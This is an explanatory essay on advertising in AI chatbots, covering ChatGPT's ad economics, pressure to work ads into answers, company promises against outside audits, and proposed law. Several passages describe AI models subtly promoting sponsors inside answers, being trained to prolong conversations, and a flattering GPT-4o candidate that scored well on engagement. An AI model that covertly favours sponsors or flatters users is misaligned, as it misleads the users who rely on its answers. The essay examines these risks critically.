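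Even a real fall would not necessarily mean that people found ChatGPT less useful. Some may have clicked an ad instead of the link in the answer above it. Visitors who came through unpaid links bought at about the same rate as before. The data doesn't show which visitors saw ads or which plan they were on. Comparing Free users with subscribers on ad-free plans in the same country would be much more convincing.

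(Grips Intelligence, an e-commerce data company, supplied the data for free. Kaiser advises Grips and used to work there, but the paper states that Grips had no role in the research and has no commercial relationship with OpenAI.)

The evidence that these shops earned little from the ads is therefore much stronger than the evidence that ads reduced ChatGPT's referrals. OpenAI reported in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust. This doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI did not say what those measures were, and people may trust an answer that ads have made worse.

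### The pressure to move ads into the answer

OpenAI would need to increase its ad revenue per free user about 40-fold to reach the 2030 figure. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* reports that 43.4% of eligible American users see ads. If that share were the same everywhere, showing ads to all eligible users would raise revenue only 2.3-fold. The rest of the increase would have to come from more ads per person or more money per ad.

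Kaiser and Schulze suggest that clicks may be worth so little because the ads are separate from the answers. Putting ads inside the answers might make clicks more valuable, but it could also make people distrust what ChatGPT tells them. OpenAI says it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More* describes an existing format in which users chat with a company's own AI agent, which the company can promote as an ad. The conversation is then a form of advertising, so the company has an interest in keeping it going.

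Making a model favour sponsors is technically easy. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes a version of ChatGPT that subtly worked personalized ads into its answers. This took only instructions to the model, without retraining, and adding retrieved information allowed it to promote obscure products as well. The paper is not evidence that any company's assistant favours sponsors.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a theoretical model of the economic trade-off in putting ads in AI assistants. Ads can pay for a better assistant and bring it to people who wouldn't subscribe. They can also make the assistant less useful than its ability allows, partly because people worried about privacy may withhold details it needs. In the model, improving the assistant makes its ads more valuable, but users also lose more from each interruption. Advertising can leave some consumers worse off, including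 subscribers who never see an ad.

According to an anonymous web page, *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?*, the AI search engine Perplexity tested ads in 2024 and 2025, dropped them in February 2026, and presented the decision as a matter of trust. Dropping ads also sets Perplexity apart from its competitor ChatGPT, which started showing them the same month.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI tells users that its ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter the answers. An outsider has confirmed part of this. *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop* describes recordings of the data that ChatGPT sent to phones, in which each ad arrived as a separate object alongside the model's text. The recordings can't show how OpenAI trained the model.

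The table separates what the companies promise from what outsiders have observed. Nobody seems to have published an independent audit of how any of these companies keeps advertising or engagement out of training.

| Statement | Who supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's ads arrive separately from its text | OpenAI and the recordings | Observed from outside |
| Advertisers can't change ChatGPT's answers | OpenAI | Promise without a public audit |
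| OpenAI doesn't optimize for time spent | OpenAI | Promise without a public audit |
| Partnerships don't influence ChatGPT's product results | OpenAI, until late 2026 | Withdrawn, with no evidence of influence |
| Claude shows no ads in conversations | Anthropic | Promise that users can check |

Separating the ad system from the chat model would stop an advertiser from buying a better mention, but ads could still shape later answers if OpenAI counted ad clicks when choosing which chat model to release. OpenAI could also keep its promise not to optimize for time spent and still choose models by how many people return each day. The flattering GPT-4o candidate did well on that measure.

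Kaiser and Schulze found no detectable increase in a shop's traffic from other channels around the time it received its first paid click from ChatGPT, compared with similar shops that hadn't advertised. If those channels include ordinary links in ChatGPT's answers, this is weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't favour advertisers outside the ads, though the test could rule out only large increases.

A better check would be to ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions on free and ad-free accounts, before and after particular brands began to advertise. That could catch favouritism that OpenAI applied only to accounts with ads. It would miss a habit, such as drawing out conversations, that was trained into a model both groups use. To look for such a habit, an auditor would need to see the training rewards and the measures OpenAI uses to approve a launch.

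At the end of October, OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* told users that ChatGPT selected product results independently and that OpenAI's partnerships did not influence them. By early December, the page said only that product results are not ads, and explained how ChatGPT selects products and merchants. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Product Results May Be Influenced By OpenAI Partnerships* reported the change, but its headline goes further than the evidence. OpenAI may have removed the sentence out of legal caution, or because it plans arrangements that would make it untrue. The page still lists price, availability and quality among the factors that affect how ChatGPT ranks merchants.

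Anthropic's promise is easier to check, because a user can see whether Claude's conversations contain ads. It has also been good for business. Anthropic mocked chatbot advertising in its Super Bowl commercials, and Claude's daily downloads more than tripled between January and mid-February, peaking at about 225,000, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. Having no ads removes one reason to reward engagement, but a company that sells subscriptions still benefits when people use its assistant enough to pay for it.

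*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which compares companies' official documents, reports that Google already sells ads in AI search. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, predicted in an early paper that search engines funded by ads would be biased towards advertisers and away from consumers, as quoted in Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*. The 2026 comparison also covers Meta, whose documents describe shopping features in its assistant but don't disclose whether advertisers can pay for placement or ranking in its replies, though this omission isn't evidence that they can.

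### What the law adds

*Monetizing Intelligence* reports that U.S. Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act. The bill would ban chatbot advertising to minors. OpenAI says it already shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, based on their stated age and an age-prediction model. A law would prevent OpenAI from dropping this policy when revenue was short. But the ban would not regulate what companies reward their chatbots for, for users of any age.

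A company's own promises can also have legal consequences. In 2011, Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, over its privacy promises. An app later harvested data on up to 87 million of its users, which led to a $5 billion penalty in 2019, as Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* recalls. Regulators in that case could establish where the data had gone. A broken promise about what a company optimizes for would be harder to prove, because the evidence would be in its training rewards and launch decisions.
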